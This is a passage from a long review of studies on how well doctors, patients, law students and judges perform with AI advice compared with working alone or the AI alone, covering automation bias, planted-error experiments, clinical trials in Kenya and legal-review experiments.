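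*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) qualifies the result about skill. Martin reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists, scoring each answer as either right or wrong. Across the 15 findings, most of which were absent in most patients, accuracy rose slightly, from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Skill alone again had no clear link to the size of the gain (p = 0.052). But less skilled radiologists gained more than others whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, and radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy better gained more than others of equal skill. These associations are modest, at 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation, and neither was clear in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues used.

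AI did little to even out differences in skill. Radiologists who did better alone mostly did better with AI too. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, likewise found that junior doctors using AI remained less accurate than senior ones, after adjusting for the type of scan.

The accuracy of the AI's answer was a much better guide. Yu and colleagues grouped cases by how far the AI's probability was from the expert panel's.

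| AI's error on the case | Change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | −0.7 points |
| 20–40 points | +1.5 points |
| 40–60 points | +3.6 points |
| 60–80 points | +6.6 points |
| Over 80 points | +16.8 points |

The harm rises steadily with the AI's error, with no sign that moderately wrong answers do the most harm. Very large errors did a lot of harm but left the overall average almost unchanged because they were rare. Only 371 assessments fell in the bottom row, compared with 176,130 in the top row.

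The direction of the AI's error also mattered. An AI probability that was 20 to 40 points too low reduced radiologists' error by 2.7 points, while one that was 20 to 40 points too high increased it by 2.9. Radiologists tended to give higher probabilities than the panel's verdicts justified, so a prediction that was too low may have corrected them by chance. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from such patterns, because the AI's error is related to how likely the disease was.

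### Experiments that plant errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the most widely cited figures on automation bias in radiology. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), inexperienced readers gave the correct rating almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. The very experienced group had only five readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, and their accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%.

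These numbers measure susceptibility, which is how strongly a wrong suggestion pulls people away from the right answer. They don't measure net harm, because the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong and compared right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice. Suppose the inexperienced readers would have scored 60% alone. Right advice then adds 20 points and wrong advice subtracts 40, so the AI helps overall if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If they would have scored 70% alone, it has to be right more than five-sixths of the time to help overall.

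The supposed AI was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Combining the two scores for each group gives an overall accuracy of at most about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers would therefore have done better by copying every suggestion, including the planted errors.

An advantage of planting errors is that researchers can put wrong advice on ordinary images. An AI's natural errors tend to fall on difficult ones, where readers would struggle anyway. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts simulated reading experiments among the designs that can suggest a hypothesis about harm but not establish it.

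*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study from 2025, included readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience seems to have protected readers completely in this study but only partly in the mammogram experiment, and neither study tested many experts.

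Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, did the opposite and used only cases that the AI had got right. They showed 231 emergency doctors 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a collapsed lung. In subtle cases, the share of collapsed lungs that doctors caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0% after they saw the AI's answer. That measure could not fall, because it counted a case as caught if the doctor had recognised it at first or ordered a CT scan afterwards. A more informative result is that doctors who had initially seen nothing ordered a CT scan after only 62% of the AI's correct alerts. The doctors did worse than the AI alone, but that comparison is artificial because the AI scored 100% only after the researchers had removed its errors.

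AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study, led by Yan Chen, that used a commercial tool's real errors. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On the 60 cases analysed, the tool alone found 26 of 40 cancers and correctly cleared six of 20 healthy women, an accuracy of 53%.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or four to five more missed cancers per reader. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely with the tool. On the 14 healthy women the AI wrongly flagged, readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The tool marked spots with suspicion scores as low as 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured a reader who was already worried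 about a spot. These two results exclude any benefit on the 32 cases the AI got right, so they don't show whether the tool did more harm than good. They do suggest that an AI's failure to mark a cancer is more dangerous than a false alarm, which a reader can inspect and dismiss.

Of the three versions of the claim, these experiments best support "worse than the better one". Judged against the expert panel, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did about as well with the AI as without it, so on average they did worse than the AI alone. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammograms, also found no significant improvement from AI help for either junior or senior radiologists. "Worse than both" can happen in single cases, but none of these studies shows that it happens on average. They also can't show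 a reversal, because none gave radiologists tools of different overall reliability.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew that no patient depended on their answers, but they apparently tried as hard as radiologists do at work, at least when they had no AI to help them. Their unaided answers disagreed with the expert panel in 19.4% of cases, the same rate as the reports that hospital radiologists had originally written for the same patients.

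A larger difference is how often cancers and AI errors occur. Two-thirds of the cases in Chen's study were cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of women with cancer and healthy women, partly to examine how such a high rate affects readers. In routine screening, radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women, according to a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews. Radiologists at work therefore see long runs of normal images and very few cancers that the AI has missed. The cockpit experiments suggest that people watch less closely under such conditions, so a reader study with many cancers and AI errors may understate complacency.

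Most reader studies also end before people have had time to form habits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) follows nearly 400 radiologists using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking.

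## Randomised trials with doctors using decision support

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment did one job and gave its answers as probabilities. Since late 2023, researchers have also tested doctors with general-purpose chatbots, which suggest diagnoses, give reasons and answer follow-up questions. Most of these trials use *vignettes*, written summaries of real patients' cases. Doctors described here as "unaided" have no AI but can usually still consult their normal references.

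### A chatbot that barely helped

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the AI.

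Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. That score comes from only 18 answers (three runs through six cases), so its lead over unaided doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. But on the median scores, GPT-4 alone did 18 points better than unaided doctors, while doctors with access to it did only two points better.

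Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting was part of the reason. They refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts and gave it every case in full. The doctors typed whatever they liked, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used such a chatbot at most once before. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. The trial tested none of these explanations, as Sánchez points out.

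The two explanations have different implications for the middle-band question. If doctors dismissed good advice, they were bad at settling disagreements with the AI, which means a low q in the model of choosing between two answers. If they prompted badly, the AI gave them worse answers than the ones that scored 92%, so the gap between the team and its AI was smaller than it looks.

The 92% also overstates what GPT-4 could have done in a clinic. Doctors had already done a large part of the diagnostic work by interviewing and examining these patients, picking out the relevant facts and writing them up.

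### Changing how doctors and the AI work together

Doctors did better with GPT-4 in a trial of treatment and testing decisions. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had 92 doctors work through five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case.

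The scoring favoured the AI group somewhat. Graders gave points for correct statements and took none off for wrong ones, so a doctor who added the AI's suggestions to their own could gain marks even if some of those suggestions were bad. A scale like this can hardly show AI making a doctor worse. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7. Separate ratings of potential harm differed little between the groups. With GPT-4, 4.2% of answers carried a high likelihood of harm and 8.5% a medium one, compared with 2.9% and 11.4% without it.

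Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six vignettes and scoring scheme of the 2024 trial but changed the tool. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently and then to set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and could then revise them.

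Doctors averaged 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% when they saw it after making their own assessment, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%. Doctors gained far more from the AI than in the 2024 trial. Better AI can't explain the difference, because the cases were the same and the AI's score was nearly the same, as was the doctors' unaided score. The redesigned tool probably helped, but the doctors were also more used to chatbots, with 39% using one at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. These two influences can't be separated because doctors weren't randomly assigned to the old or the new tool.

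In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did no worse overall than those who gave their own answer first, and they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before making up their own minds. Such deference is useful when the AI is usually right. In the heart-sound experiment the AI was failing, but making doctors answer first didn't protect them.

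The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in the group where doctors answered first, compared with 3% in the other group, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. In terms of Kong and colleagues' model, the doctors' input increased the overlap between the two opinions, which left the AI with less to add. Doctors who saw their own diagnoses repeated might also have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

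Doctors sometimes did worse after getting a second opinion from the AI. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, rose in 52 and stayed the same in 83.

The largest gain came in a trial in Pakistan. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained doctors to use AI, then gave a random selection of them access to a chatbot. The 58 doctors who finished averaged 71.4% with the AI and 42.6% without it. The AI alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, the training lasted 20 hours and the AI was GPT-4o. Doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and context that the AI had missed, so someone who knew when to overrule the AI could have beaten it. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial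 didn't measure how much of the gain came from training.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
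| Qazi and colleagues, trained doctors | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |

In every row, doctors with AI scored above doctors without it and below the AI alone, so none of these trials suggests that doctors with AI did worse than both. The difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone is not statistically significant in the 2025 trial or in either group of the 2026 trial, and all comparisons with the AI alone are imprecise because there were few AI answers.

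Every trial used a version of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the AI's score varied mainly because the tasks and scoring did. The table therefore doesn't show that the gap widens as AI improves, even though the smallest gap goes with the lowest AI score. On the one set of cases used in two of the trials, the gap shrank from 16 points to between two and five, while the AI performed about equally well in both.

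GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by 2026 standards, so the gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone may well be larger now if doctors have not learned to give AI more weight. Care could still improve as the gap widens, since people in the pooled experiments gained more from stronger AIs even as they fell further short of them.

### Planted errors

Qazi and colleagues also tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, again with 20 hours of training, diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half got the original recommendations, which contained no errors. The other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the six vignettes.

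Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Despite their training, doctors given flawed advice had a correct leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given error-free advice. If both groups did equally well on the three vignettes with sound advice, the doctors given flawed advice were still right on about 62% of the three with planted errors.

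Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that any wrong information would have this effect, whether or not it came from an AI. The trial can't rule this out, because it had no comparison group of doctors who got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It therefore shows that doctors can be misled, but not that they trust machines too readily.

Experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas give the objection some support. *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that doctors saw fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in the "highly sensitive" one. In another experiment, doctors failed to notice that the drug had no effect. Viñas attributes this partly to a *causal illusion*,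 the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. People can have this illusion without AI, but a label that seems authoritative may encourage it.

Whether Zwaan and colleagues are right matters little for the middle-band hypothesis. Even if doctors tend to believe wrong information from any source, a more reliable AI gives them less of it. The planted errors in effect compared an AI that was right half the time with one that was always right, and doctors did better with the one that was always right. This is only weak evidence against the idea that doctors can do worse with a more reliable AI, because they had no time to grow complacent over six cases in 75 minutes and the trial tested no level of reliability in between.

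This trial also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether half-wrong advice is worse than none. Its doctors scored 73.3% with flawed advice, while the unaided doctors in the other Pakistani trial scored 42.6%. That comparison is loose, because the doctors were different and the cases may have been too, but it gives no reason to think that the flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have unaided.

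Even senior specialists miss some flaws when they review an AI's work. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (2026), experienced heart surgeons rated five models' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw reference answers and could change their ratings. They left about 90% of ratings unchanged, changed 7.6% from favourable to unfavourable, and changed 2.6% the other way. Their mistakes were therefore about three times as likely to be accepting a bad answer as rejecting a good one.

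### In Kenyan clinics

Vignettes can't show what happens when a clinician has a queue of patients. The best evidence on that comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers treat most patients. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and an internship but are not physicians.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes as they fill in the patient's record. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns and a red one for serious concerns. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. The clinician does the work and the tool checks it, which reverses the arrangement in which a person supervises an AI. A clinician who ignores the tool is no worse off than without it, and a wrong warning does harm only if the clinician acts on it or wastes time on it. Njeri, a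 clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home (Michigan Public, 2026).

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the AI decision support tool. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Based on the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

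At first the tool made much less difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether clinicians could see the warnings or the tool was only recording them. Penda's managers judged most of the warnings to be sound, so clinicians were ignoring good advice. The managers sped up the software, coached staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

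Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. The share of their visits in which the AI's *first* assessment was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group showed no such fall.

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The reviewers saw only written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may make their care look better than it was. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The study found no clear benefit to patients. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

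A later trial at the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' outcomes more thoroughly. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group.

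The raw percentages were slightly better without AI, but the adjusted result was better with it. The two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. So the tool probably caused no large harm or benefit, at least within two weeks.

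The trial also shows how clinicians treated the warnings when nobody pressed them to comply. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice with red warnings and judged 91.8% mostly or entirely sound and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice of how far to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Any problem these clinicians had with AI was that they relied too little on good advice, rather than being complacent.

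Doctors may pay just as little attention to an AI that reports to them before they see the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared the notes of specialists whose patients had first talked to a chatbot with those of specialists whose patients had not. The two sets were indistinguishable, both by statistical classification and when their diagnoses, tests and treatments were compared. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions, but the result would be the same if doctors had ignored those conclusions.

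### Warnings that are usually wrong

Hospitals had automated warnings long before chatbots, and many of them are near the bottom of the reliability scale. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues found in 2014 that doctors overrode 53% of medication alerts for outpatients and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. By that count, doctors wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all the alerts.

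Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to predict. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used prediction model from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, on more than 38,000 hospital stays. At the usual setting, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Yet the sepsis model was right for about 80% of all patients, because most of them neither developed sepsis nor set off an alert. As with the air traffic program, its reliability depends on what one counts. The share of alerts that are correct matters more to the person who has to respond.

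A reversal would require people to ignore unreliable tools, and the override rates suggest that they do, at least when false alarms keep interrupting their work. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians followed at least part of the advice behind 77% of the red warnings. Clinicians therefore seem to pay more attention to better warnings, but the advice in that trial was nearly always sound. The comparison is also between different tools in very different health systems. Nobody seems to have tested the range in between by giving similar clinicians warnings that are right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time.

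### When patients ask the AI themselves

The clearest case of people doing worse with AI than without it comes from a study of the general public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they liked, such as a search engine.

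When given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. On how urgently to seek care, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and people using them less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. So in identifying conditions, people working with the AI did worse than both the AI alone and people without it, though the people without it had a search engine.

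Transcripts of the conversations show that information was lost at two points. Many people left out important details when they described the situation, and the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations, well below their score on the full descriptions. People then often failed to pick the right suggestion from those they had received, which lowered the success rate by about as much again, to about one-third.

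Neither step looks like complacency. These users had not seen a long run of good answers that could make them complacent, and many did not adopt the correct answer even when it was in front of them. The result also makes it unclear how reliable such an AI should be considered. It was about 95% reliable when a researcher pasted in the whole case, but closer to 67% when a member of the public described the case in their own words.

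## Studies of lawyers and judges using AI

In legal work, some AI answers are very easy to check and others are nearly impossible. This matters because people can correct only the errors they can recognise. A lawyer can sometimes check an answer in seconds by opening the document behind it, whereas a doctor often can't tell on the spot whether an AI's diagnosis is right. A judge setting bail has no way to look up how a defendant will behave.

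Few legal studies score the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Only three of those described here do: an experiment with law exams, another with court paperwork, and a trial of bail decisions. Most of the others only compare people with and without AI. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who co-wrote several of them, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) give a reason in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*: lawyers have an ethical duty to make sure their work is accurate, so for the foreseeable future AI is more likely to assist them than to work alone.

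### Exams and drafting

Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave law school exams to students with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained a lot, while those at the top did worse with it. They also graded exams that GPT-4 had written by itself. With the best prompts, it outscored both the average student working alone and the average student using it. The evidence on individual students is weaker because the groups with and without AI did not match perfectly.

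Choi and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial of work that junior lawyers do. In the summer of 2023, sixty law students trained for several hours in using GPT-4 and then completed four tasks, some with it and some without. Graders did not know which answers had involved AI.

| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
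| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

The students worked faster on every task, but the quality of their work barely changed. The small drop on the memo is not good evidence of harm. Where GPT-4 helped, weaker students gained most. Before seeing any grades, students also correctly guessed which tasks it had helped with most. This suggests that they could have learned when to use it.

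Later tools improved quality as well. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI or with no AI. OpenAI's o1-preview is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Vincent AI is a legal tool that uses *retrieval*, meaning it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. The trial involved 127 students at two universities, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

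Both o1-preview and Vincent AI significantly improved the quality of students' work, and productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Students with o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but their work included some invented material. Students with Vincent AI produced about as little invented material as students with no AI.

The tools of 2024 were better than GPT-4, and students gained more from them. This is only weak evidence against a reversal, because the trials used different tasks and students.

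AI can still make good work worse. Four Minnesota Law professors ran a 2026 trial, described in the school's *Research Insights*, to test whether AI improves legal work or erodes lawyers' reasoning. About 100 students wrote a memo on the law in a packet of materials, answered questions about that law, applied it to a set of facts in a second memo, and then revised the second memo. One group had AI for the first and last tasks, and the other had it only for the last, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Having AI at the start did not harm students' later understanding. But revising with AI tended to improve weak drafts and make the best ones worse, according to TaxProf Blog. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* attributes the decline among stronger writers to fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the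 AI.

Chance could produce the same pattern, because a draft that got a high grade partly by luck tends to get a lower one next time. Everyone in this trial revised with AI, so there was no group revising without it to show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

### How reliable legal research tools are

These trials do not show how reliable the AI was on its own. The best-known figures for legal research come from Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University, who put about 200 questions to commercial tools in 2024. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters used retrieval, but between 17% and 33% of their answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. GPT-4, without retrieval, made these errors more often.

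Those figures are now dated. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared ChatGPT and three legal tools with lawyers on a similar number of research questions. All four scored somewhat higher overall than the lawyers, who worked without AI. Neither study tested lawyers using the tools, so neither shows how many of the tools' errors a lawyer would catch.

How easily lawyers can catch an AI's errors depends partly on the type of error. They can expose an invented case by searching for it, although courts keep receiving filings from lawyers who didn't. They have to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the point it is cited for. Retrieval mainly removes invented cases, so lawyers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if they check as carefully as before.

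### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) did measure all three on the same cases. A *default judgment* is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond only 6% of the time, so the court has to check the lender's or debt buyer's paperwork itself. Staff review up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes checking each one against over a dozen legal requirements.

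Courts miss many errors in debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect them. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before the judgment.

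The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1 to check seven requirements. For each one, the software finds the relevant pages of the case file and has the model copy out the passages relevant to it. The software then searches the file for those passages and discards any it can't find. The model uses the remaining passages to write a verdict, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation. The user can click on each quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

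In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group had the assistant. The researchers scored everyone against the majority view of three trained annotators.

| Requirement | Unaided reviewers | Assistant alone | Reviewers with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
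| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Reviewers with the assistant scored 5.3 points higher on average than unaided reviewers and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Their average lead over the assistant was one point, which is not statistically significant. But even a tie would be a good result compared with the pooled experiments, where teams usually did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the person.

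Reviewers with the assistant did better than unaided reviewers mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Based on the published rates for the five requirements that had defects, unaided reviewers caught 67 of 89 defects and wrongly rejected about 130 valid entries. Reviewers with the assistant caught 75 and wrongly rejected about 70. So they were less suspicious but did not miss more defects overall, whereas complacent reviewers would be expected to miss more.

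Worledge and colleagues report that the assistant gave about 104 wrong recommendations out of 1,428, and that reviewers caught most of them. But unaided reviewers got slightly more of those same questions right, so the wrong advice did mislead some people. In the study by Shi and colleagues, panels of people checking AI answers lost far more of their useful corrections than these reviewers did.

Reviewers also changed some correct recommendations to wrong ones. Their final answers contained about 90 errors. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's 104 errors, fewer than 52 of those remained, so reviewers must have introduced roughly 40 or more of the 90. They corrected only about 14 more recommendations than they made wrong, which explains why their lead over the assistant is so small.

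Checking was practical because each question was narrow and the answer was somewhere in a file of about 55 pages. Confirming a highlighted date takes much less time than finding it in the file. The significant gains in accuracy were on the payment date, the amount owed and the address, which all require searching several pages. Tracing who has owned a debt takes more reasoning, and neither speed nor accuracy improved significantly on that question.

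The experiment can't prove that the quotations made the difference, because no group received the recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues cite a related experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Students whose AI highlighted the original text finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights appear in the original document, so readers don't have to search for the relevant passage as they would to check a summary.

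Court staff might respond differently from students. They know the work better, but have less than half the time and no checklist like the one in the experiment. The court rejected none of the 92 requests the researchers sampled, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The students were much more willing to reject cases, so the court may benefit more from help in spotting defects. The assistant may also do more harm there over time, because staff could become complacent, which the students had little chance to do in one evening. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

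### Outcomes that nobody sees

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant may go free until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a *pretrial risk score*, a prediction of whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. One of the most common, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and flags some defendants as likely to be arrested for violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. The assessment is a much simpler kind of AI than a chatbot, but its users face the same choice between following advice and overriding it.

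The result is hard to judge because of the *selective labels problem*. Detaining someone is a mistake if they would have behaved well when released, but outcomes are visible only for the people whom judges released. If a risk score recommends releasing 100 people and the judge detains them all, the records can't show whether the recommendation or the judge's decision was correct.

The judges face the same gap in feedback. A judge who releases someone dangerous may hear about the next arrest, but one who detains someone harmless never finds out that the person was safe to release. Practice with such one-sided feedback may teach a judge little about when to override the score.

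### A randomised trial of bail advice

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked around part of the problem in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. The researchers counted a signature bond as an error if the person was arrested again, and cash bail as an error if the person would not have been arrested again under a signature bond.

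An invented example shows why randomisation helps. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge gives 700 of them signature bonds, and 140 of those are arrested again. With it, the judge gives 720 signature bonds, and 145 people are arrested again. The score therefore leads to five more mistaken releases, but it also raises the number of correct releases from 560 to 575. Because the halves are random, each should contain the same number of people who would behave well, so 15 more correct releases means 15 fewer needless demands for cash bail. Overall, the judge makes ten fewer mistakes with the score, and researchers can calculate this without knowing how anyone given cash bail would have behaved.

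In 1,891 real cases, the score made no clear difference to the judge's error rate. It did influence decisions a little, as the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it.

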